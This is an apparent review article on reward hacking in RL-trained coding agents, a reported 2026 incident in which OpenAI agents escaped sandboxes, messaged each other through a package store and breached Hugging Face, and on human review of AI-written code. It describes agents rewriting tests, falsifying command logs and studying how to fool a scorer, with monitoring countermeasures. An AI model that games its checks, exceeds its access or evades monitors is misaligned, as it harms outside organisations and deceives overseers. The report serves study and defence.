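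EleutherAI then trained models to imitate examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

*Steering RL Training* reports nearly the opposite for the smaller Qwen3-4B. The model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of attempts before training, and cheated in 79% after 200 steps. The prompt gave no hint that an exploit existed. It mentioned only that a function called `run_tests()` would check the answer, and the model discovered that it could write its own version of that function.

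The number of exploits probably explains much of the difference. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, one trick worked on every problem. Each step used 256 rollouts, so at a rate of 0.09% a cheat would turn up about once every four or five steps. A cheat that is the only success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of about +3.87 under GRPO, and the same trick works again on the next problem. With 26 exploits, one found on one problem doesn't work on most of the others. A single fault shared by a whole set of training tasks may therefore be more dangerous than many different faults.

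### Putting the cheating where it can be deleted

The simplest response to cheating that a monitor can recognise is to penalise the cheating. In the Qwen3-4B experiments, a penalty based on a perfect monitor held the cheating rate at about 0%. But when the researchers made that monitor wrong 10% of the time, the model still learned to cheat in one run out of three.

A monitor's errors do more harm when they follow a pattern. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game in which the model could cheat by replacing the test, removing a rule, or substituting an easier problem. Their monitor caught only replaced tests. When they penalized the cheating it caught, the model stopped replacing tests and instead removed the rule in about 26% of attempts, so a developer who trusted the monitor would have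 thought the model was honest.

Their alternative, GRAFT, doesn't change the reward but controls which weights learn from each rollout. The team adds two groups of new neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete. Ordinary rollouts train both groups, while rollouts flagged by the monitor train only the group that will be deleted. At the same time, the model trains on other programming problems that have no exploits, using only the neurons it will keep. After training, the team deletes the second group.

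Before that removal, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before RL. The kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect never became common during training, presumably because replacing the test already earned the full reward, so other tricks would have earned nothing extra. When the team updated both groups on every rollout, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the removal, so the routing was necessary.

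In the main version of the game, inoculation prompting reduced cheating without eliminating it, but it did as well as GRAFT when half of the prompts offered no way to cheat. Ward and colleagues have also used the method on recorded agentic coding sessions with a 32-billion-parameter model, but not yet for RL in full software projects. Such projects offer many more ways to cheat, and it's unclear whether a monitor that covers only a few of them would be enough.

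### Cheating that spreads through shared code

Agents increasingly work in teams and reuse each other's code. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that cheats can spread the habit to others. They trained small open models first on documents about the three exploits and then with RL. They then took code from these models that had passed its tests and gave it to other agents as reference material for new tasks. They counted a cheat only if the new code contained a known exploit, passed the exploitable tests, and failed a strict check.

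The table shows how often the receiving agent cheated after seeing ten pieces of code.

| Receiving model | Code that changes the test reports | Code that exits early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

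Most smaller models stayed near zero, probably because they couldn't recognise or reproduce the exploit, but a capable model doesn't necessarily copy it either, as GPT-5.5 shows. An agent may include a `conftest.py` file because it looks like a normal part of a test setup and its colleagues' successful code always has one, so these rates don't mean that Opus 4.7 adopted a bad character. The user still gets code that only appears to work. No weights changed, so the effect should disappear once the reference material is removed.

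Whether a rare cheat spreads depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose each agent sees k earlier solutions, copies a cheat with probability θ if one of them contains it, and otherwise solves the task honestly with probability u. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing code changes at each round by a factor of about

kθ / u

With five references and a 5% chance of copying, kθ is 0.25. The factor is then 0.28 on easy tasks where u is 0.9, so the cheat dies out, but 1.25 on hard tasks where u is 0.2, so it spreads. This fits what Hu and colleagues saw on hard tasks, where cheating persisted in several chains of agents after the original source had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the early-exit cheat became more common along the chain. The justifications for it in the code also became more convincing. Fewer cheats got through when the coding agent or a separate agent reviewed the work,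 but reviewing agents sometimes rejected honest solutions too.

### Reward hacking in released models

Laboratories publish some of their own measurements in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Ward and colleagues cite six recent cards as evidence that frontier models still reward hack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates on tasks with no honest solution:

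| Task and instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction about hacking | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row and responded better to instructions not to cheat. It still cheated on one in five impossible coding tasks after being explicitly told not to. These rates would be much lower in everyday work, where most tasks have an honest solution, but users sometimes ask for things that can't be done. According to the summary, the card reports no clear deceptive actions unrelated to completing a task and no sign of unexpected goals. This is closer to Hacker-Opus's behaviour than to the 2025 model's.

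Such tests may not find everything. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behave worse in practice than their system cards suggest, especially by making work look more successful than it is. This is one user's experience, not a measurement. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* similarly concedes that pre-release audits of later models gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Anthropic has since added a test that gives the agent a misconfigured hacking exercise it cannot solve without attacking something outside the permitted targets.

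## OpenAI in 2026: agents that reached outside systems, and the training pauses

The cheating described so far mostly damaged the agents' own training, but in 2026 agents at OpenAI also harmed other companies. In July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI paused part of its RL training that summer, and paused again in September after an agent in a training run reached the internet.

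### Missing files and early warnings

The trouble began during a training run on May 8, according to OpenAI's technical report on the attack. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files but had no internet connection. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to get online by attacking an internal store of software packages, one of the few services it could reach, but this attack failed.

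Four days later, an agent in another training run couldn't get a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Agents working on separate tasks found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time.

The next warnings came from agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, which asks an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On June 26, agents taking the test gained administrator rights over the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents' heavy use of the store crashed it. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the store and resumed its cyber tests on July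 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also being tested. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym and, to measure the models' full ability, had left out some of the safeguards that customers' agents have. By July 8, some of the agents were back on the internet.

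METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what the agents did. About 1,200 agents found a new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

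Between July 11 and 13, the agents used login details that other people had exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own code on its servers. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded private code and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) lists four other services as targets.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 19, agents in further tests broke into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and triggered an alert that led investigators to the stolen login details. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models the next day.

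On the same day, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), in which it said that employees using a model trained for long tasks had seen failures in everyday use that its pre-release tests didn't cover. The company suspended their access, then restored it in limited form with more monitoring.

### What the agents wanted from the scorer

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would help them pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report also says they were trying to find solutions online. METR, however, studied the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the scorer worked.

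In ExploitGym, an agent proves its success by submitting a secret code that it should be able to get only by attacking the target program. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the codes instead. But after reading the benchmark's paper, they expected the scorer to also read the record of each attempt and reject any code obtained the wrong way. They aimed to learn how this check worked from other test records on Hugging Face so that they could fool it.

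Hundreds of agents attacked a real company to get around such a check, but OpenAI's scorer didn't have one. An agent that submitted the calculated code would have passed.

Impossible tasks drove much of this. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. We can compare how often a task of each kind came up:

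(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. The agents' instructions allowed only one method of attack, and their reasoning shows that they knew the attack on Hugging Face was outside their assignment. Those that joined did so because they expected it to help the group. At least one agent refused after judging another agent's activity to be malicious, according to a passage that a reader quotes under the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

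### Did reinforcement learning cause it?

METR's finding is strong evidence that the agents were pursuing a passing score instead of the assigned task, but it doesn't show how they acquired that tendency. Test scores don't normally change a model's weights, so training did not reward this break-in. The agents may have learned to pursue scores during RL or inferred from their instructions that passing was what mattered. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour, and METR couldn't run the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

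OpenAI's review of old training records is better evidence on this point. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original, much as in Mechanize's replication training. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a positive reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for that. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time, and was also rewarded.

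OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training runs that produced the models in the attack. Agents also probed systems outside the task more often as one of the internal model's runs went on. In one run, unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

This makes RL a likely contributor, since we would expect this pattern if rewards were reinforcing the behaviour. Anthropic's experiments had also already shown that training on cheats can lead to wider misconduct. But OpenAI has not published a comparison run without the faulty tasks, and the model was also becoming more capable, so it may have found more openings for that reason alone. Its training in teamwork probably mattered too. OpenAI thinks agents that had learned to cooperate through an official tool began to do so through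 any channel they could find.

The models' behavior also depended heavily on their instructions and harness. In OpenAI's later experiments, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they ran with the instructions and harness that customers get.

### The August pause

On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It attributed the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. Astra was not involved in the attack. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28.

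During the pause, OpenAI isolated the programs that models write more strictly and extended its monitoring to all RL training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more capable systems that review the model's actions and reasoning. The system pages staff about the most serious alerts, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. It also says the new system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

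OpenAI then tested whether Astra would cheat on the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation with tempting ways to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test after the attack and had worked on this kind of behaviour in training, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

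### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was training got past the new restrictions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that the model sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

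OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its scope, so good behaviour in one version evidently doesn't guarantee it in the next, even when the developer is looking for the problem.

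During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their containers, moved between systems and reached the internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed RL on October 1, this time without internet access.

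OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a more difficult route could still exist. Rajan's audits of coding tasks showed that a stronger model can find weaknesses an earlier search missed, and the models OpenAI is now training may become stronger than the ones that tested the barriers.

### Why the agents had connections at all

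Coding agents need software packages, and some tasks also require a browser or a live service. If developers remove these, training becomes less like the work that customers want done. As a compromise, OpenAI provided an internal package store and, for some tasks, controlled access to websites, rather than giving every agent open internet access. But many agents shared the store, and it could fetch material from outside, so they used it to communicate with each other and to reach outside systems.

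In a sealed container, an agent that cheats can spoil the training data and waste computing time. Each connection outside the container adds other people's systems to what the agent can damage. The danger depends on everything the agent can reach, even indirectly, since a service with internet access may pass on the agent's requests.

Cutting the connection can also cause trouble if the tasks still depend on it. In May, the agents began probing because they couldn't get the files they needed, and OpenAI found this behaviour especially common when tools or internet access didn't work as expected. A developer therefore has to put the necessary files inside the environment, as Xiaomi did with software packages, or remove the tasks that need them. Either way, the agent gets less practice with services that change while it works.

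Anthropic chose what to pause by environment, whereas OpenAI chose mainly by model and stopped work on its most capable ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

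Pausing only risky environments lets other training continue, but the developer must know which environments are risky. OpenAI's first warnings came from a spreadsheet and a missing protein file, which few people would have identified as risks. Pausing by model doesn't require that knowledge, but it stops a lot of harmless work and can miss a less capable model that has a dangerous connection.

### Keeping the model's reasoning from graders

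Xiaomi and Poolside favour graders that read the whole attempt. OpenAI lets its monitors read a model's reasoning but tries to keep that reasoning out of the score, because scoring it could train the model to write innocent-looking reasoning regardless of what it was doing.

The July attack gives some support to this practice. The agents extensively researched how to falsify the record of their actions, yet wrote openly in their reasoning that they wanted to fool the scorer. METR thinks RL may have taught the agents that scorers ignore reasoning, but says they could also have got that idea from the benchmark's paper.

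The records of the agents' actions were less dependable. METR found falsified command results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All were small, obvious experiments, but METR could have missed more skilful ones. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two describe different records.

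A developer can also break the separation by accident. According to a second-hand account, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, OpenAI disclosed in May that some RL runs had mistakenly included reasoning in the reward, affecting several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring and asked three outside groups, including METR, to check its analysis.

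### Safety cases for training runs

On September 28, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before frontier RL runs continue. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* describes a safety case as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy. Applying them to training as well would close an important gap. A safety case required only before release would not have covered the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

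For an RL run, the developer would have to argue that the agents are unlikely to attack outside systems, that the barriers would hold if the agents tried, or that staff would stop them in time. A strong case would support all three claims separately, because an argument that relies on one barrier fails if that barrier does.

The events of early July show how easily such an argument could be wrong. When OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, it could have cited the rebuilt package store and the blocks on known attacks as evidence of safety, but agents were back on the internet the next day. A useful safety case would therefore need evidence from determined attempts to break the barriers, and someone outside the project with the authority to reject it. The developer would also have to revise the safety case during the run, because RL keeps changing the model.

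### Who should investigate?

OpenAI decided when to pause, what to fix and when to resume. It also set the terms of METR's investigation, including the dates and questions it covered, and could remove non-public information from the published report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report calls these terms extremely restrictive. The commenter argues that if companies won't voluntarily give investigators the access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents.

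METR partly defends the arrangement. OpenAI gave METR's investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and extended their visit from two days to six when they asked for more data. METR took no payment apart from computing credits for the analysis, and it stands by its conclusions. But it admits considering whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for much of the reading.

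METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of future incidents, run the models involved and examine their training data. Access to training data would let investigators study the part of the July case that METR had to leave out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents defying users, escaping tests or faking results.

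OpenAI responds that it already uses outside reviewers, that a committee of its foundation's board oversees its safety work, and that it publishes what it learns. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These are real checks, but they don't show whether the repairs worked. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups have not verified this.

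Companies also argue that acting alone can backfire. Anthropic once pledged to stop training powerful models if it couldn't control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that it weakened that commitment in February, arguing that a developer that pauses alone may let less careful competitors set the pace. This is a serious objection to long pauses by one company, but it is also a reason to impose the same rules on all companies. The objection is weaker against short pauses to repair a known fault. OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, though its largest run waited longer, and it still released Astra in September.

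## One firm's 802 developers: twice the code, and the people who review it

Coding agents write code much faster than people can read it. That matters because human reviewers still catch a lot that tests miss. METR, for example, found that maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed one company through this change.

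The company is mid-sized, with several hundred engineers, and sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced a "2×" mandate to double engineering productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code and did not limit how much anyone used them. It gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis.

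The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Most estimates use the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. Of these, 451 adopted an AI tool and 113 never did.

### How much of the doubling came from AI?

In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers' idle months, rose by a factor of 2.31.

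AI may not have caused all of this, since the company changed in other ways too, and the developers who adopted AI early were already more productive than the rest. He and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then removes the change over the same months among colleagues who hadn't adopted it. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 32 after adopting AI, while a colleague without it goes from 20 to 24. The first developer's output grew by a factor of 1.6 and the colleague's by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.6/1.2, or about 1.33.

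The main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Adopting a tool raised output by only about 12% at first, and the rest of the gain came as developers used AI more. A less strict comparison shows output roughly doubling after nine months. Two stricter methods give average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods attribute too much of the surge in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI, but they accept that the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

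A target based on pull requests also tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces, but that doesn't seem to have happened here, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Output also rose when each developer started using AI, not when the company announced the target. Extra working days explain at most about a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the additional code was, and some of the extra lines may just be verbose.

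He and colleagues call their results an upper envelope, meaning that most companies should expect less. This firm was young, enthusiastic about AI and willing to pay for it. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. It also had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A bank with thirty-year-old software may therefore benefit little. The limit applies only to the tools of that period, so companies using later models could exceed it.

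### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week for 20 changes, or 30 minutes each. If 40 changes arrive and the hours stay the same, the reviewer can either spend 15 minutes on each or keep spending 30 minutes and leave 20 unread every week, which adds up to 80 after four weeks. Otherwise, someone or something else has to review the other 20.

At this company, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were writing code. The number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each had roughly twice as many pull requests to review. The changes were also longer. Lines changed per developer rose 2.4-fold, and the numbers of authors and reviewers grew at about the same pace, so each reviewer had roughly 2.4 times as many lines to read. A reviewer who read them all in the same number of hours would have about 42% as much time per line.

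The company handed much of the work to software.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. About 11 of the first 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, a ninefold increase.

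The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to add, but the company's records don't show how long anyone spent reading, so we can't tell how many of these approvals were careful.

The slowest tenth of merged pull requests also took longer, at least 66 hours from first commit to merge at the peak in 2025. That figure later fell, mainly because more changes skipped substantive human review. Among pull requests that received written human comments, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from 63 before the surge. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

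### Did quality hold?

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as roughly flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, which is notable given how much human review had declined, but they're weak evidence that quality didn't fall at all.

The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, and the company had changed its reviewers. The revert rate counts pull requests that are themselves reverts but doesn't trace which earlier changes they undo, so it can't show whether AI-written code gets reverted more often than human code.

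Developers also tend to revert a change only when they notice the problem quickly. After a month, other work may depend on the faulty code, so writing a fix is easier than reverting. Agents make fixes easier still, so reverts could become rarer even if faults don't. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new AI-written code, but the records don't show which.

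Rapid growth also makes slow faults look rarer. Suppose developers eventually revert 2% of changes, but only six months after merging them. If monthly volume triples over about 13 months, it grows by around 65% in six. Each month's reverts then come from the smaller batch merged six months earlier, but are divided by the current month's larger volume, so the measured revert rate is 2%/1.65, or 1.2%. AI-written pull requests reached about 90% of the total only towards the end of the study, so many of their slower faults had not had time to appear.

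He and colleagues did look for follow-up repairs. In the week after merging their own AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging another kind. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they were probably just busier. This is reassuring about faults that the same developer notices within a week, but the test wouldn't pick up a security hole that a colleague finds the following year.

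More changes mean more failures, even if the failure rate stays constant. If one in 100 changes breaks something, a company that merges 300 changes a month instead of 100 leaves its customers and on-call engineers to deal with three breakages rather than one.

### More code, but not many more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied a much larger group, more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

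| What they counted | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases, the numbered versions that people can install, rose by only 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases themselves.

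Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human work. We can see how strong this limit is in a simplified version with one stage, where code (C) and human effort (H) have equal weight:

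output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Tripling the code without adding human effort raises output to 1.24, and unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26. To get much more, the company has to expand the human part of the work or automate it.

These results are consistent with a bottleneck in review, but they don't show that review is the cause. Much of the gain disappears before review begins, since there were 17.3 times as many lines of code but only 2.8 times as many commits. Some GitHub projects have only one developer, who needs nobody's approval. A team may also put more features into each release instead of releasing more often. The evidence about review from He and colleagues is more direct, because they could see the queue and the reviewers' load, but they had no records of releases.

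Faster review wouldn't remove the last bottleneck, which is finding people who want the software. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps has risen in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, hasn't increased in any of these stores or on the download site SourceForge. The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether users haven't found them yet. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises companies to find where people spend too much of their time and apply AI there.

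The two studies point to different reasons why the gains grew over time. At the single company, output rose with accumulated use, although the researchers couldn't separate the effect of use from that of better models. Among early users of Claude Code on GitHub, the effect declined at first and then jumped when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so Demirer and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to better models. If they are right, a company that adopts agents now could get the extra code almost immediately and would have less time to prepare its reviewers.

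### What engineers and managers report

Other companies describe similar pressure, though the firms that pay for the surveys sell remedies for it. LeadDev, which publishes material for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, with sponsorship from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say ...*, reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Since AI tools arrived, reviews had slowed for 38% of respondents and sped up for 25%.

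Of survey respondents, 47% work at organisations that rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. Only 26% were very confident that they understood it as well as human-written code, and 58% said they understood its purpose but not every detail. In most of the organisations, a person usually checks the problems that an AI reviewer flags, which removes false alarms but can't reveal problems the AI reviewer missed.

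New Relic sells software for monitoring programs after release, so it gains if companies think that review misses too many faults. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) calls the situation a "strategic opening" for such products. Hanover Research surveyed 200 American technology managers for the company, who all had a say in buying software. At the review stage, 94% rated AI-written code better than human code. Yet 78% reported more incidents in production, where customers use the software, and 82% had had at least one production failure linked to AI-written code in six months.

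The managers gave opinions, not incident records, and the survey didn't compare AI-written code with human-written code. Many large organisations would probably also report at least one failure in six months from human-written code. We'd also expect more incidents if companies released more code of the same quality. The survey is better evidence of habits than of code quality. Sixty-two percent of the managers said their teams often trust AI-written code enough to release it without checking it line by line.

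### What automated reviewers catch

Agents can make mistakes and still be worth using for code review, if they are useful compared with the hurried human reviews they replace or supplement. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, using bugs people had already confirmed. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells coding agents, so they have some stake in the outcome, but they also publish results unfavourable to automation.

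The team built 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories, and each task used a pull request with a known bug. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged. In the other half, the bug was merged, and the team traced a later fix back to the pull request that had introduced it. An agent reviewed the original pull request without being told that it contained a bug. It succeeded if a majority of three models judged that one of its five most serious comments identified the known bug.

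The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, up from a best score of 47.7% five months earlier. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found only after merging. The second figure is the better argument for automated review, because those bugs had already got past any human review the projects had.

The same figures also support keeping human reviewers. Suppose 100 bugs split as they do in the benchmark, with people catching 50 and missing 50.

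| Who reviews | Bugs missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| People only | 50 |
| Agent only | 28 |
| Both | 18 |

In this example, adding the agent to human review cuts the number of missed bugs from 50 to 18, and then removing the human reviewers raises it to 28. The real proportion of each kind of bug is unknown because the team chose equal numbers of each. Most companies would also give people less time to review a change that an agent had already approved.

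Scores fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from a large company's private code, partly because many of these bugs were impossible to recognise from the changed lines alone. The agents also did worse on large changes, were sometimes misled by descriptions of what the code did, and seldom ran it. Large changes are common in AI-written work, so automated review may be weakest on the code that companies most need it to check.

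The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms either. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines the tendency of models to find fault with correct code and warns that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. False alarms use up the human attention that automation is supposed to save. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company where developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to close pull requests.

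### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

When an agent reviews its own code, it may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. If it wrongly believes that a library function rejects negative numbers, it may leave out a check for them and then approve the code. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspection, concedes that a model family's blind spots in writing and reviewing may be correlated. It proposes requiring several reviewing agents, possibly based on different models, to agree.

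That helps less when the reviewers make similar mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 28% of bugs and their misses are independent, both will miss only about 8%. If they always miss the same bugs, the second reviewer adds nothing. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the roughly one third that chance alone would produce with four options. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so this problem could grow as models improve. But reviewing code is different from choosing an answer. In the paper's own experiment, the findings from two reviews by the same model overlapped by only 52.2%, so a second review can add something even when it comes from the same model.

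The 71.9% success rate doesn't show whether models share blind spots when they write and review code, because the benchmark's pull requests date from 2015 to 2026 and people probably wrote most of the faulty code. To measure this, researchers would have to take bugs written by one model and compare how often that model, a different model and a person find them. Until someone does this at scale, a company where agents write 90% of the pull requests and review 84% of them doesn't know how independent its reviews are.

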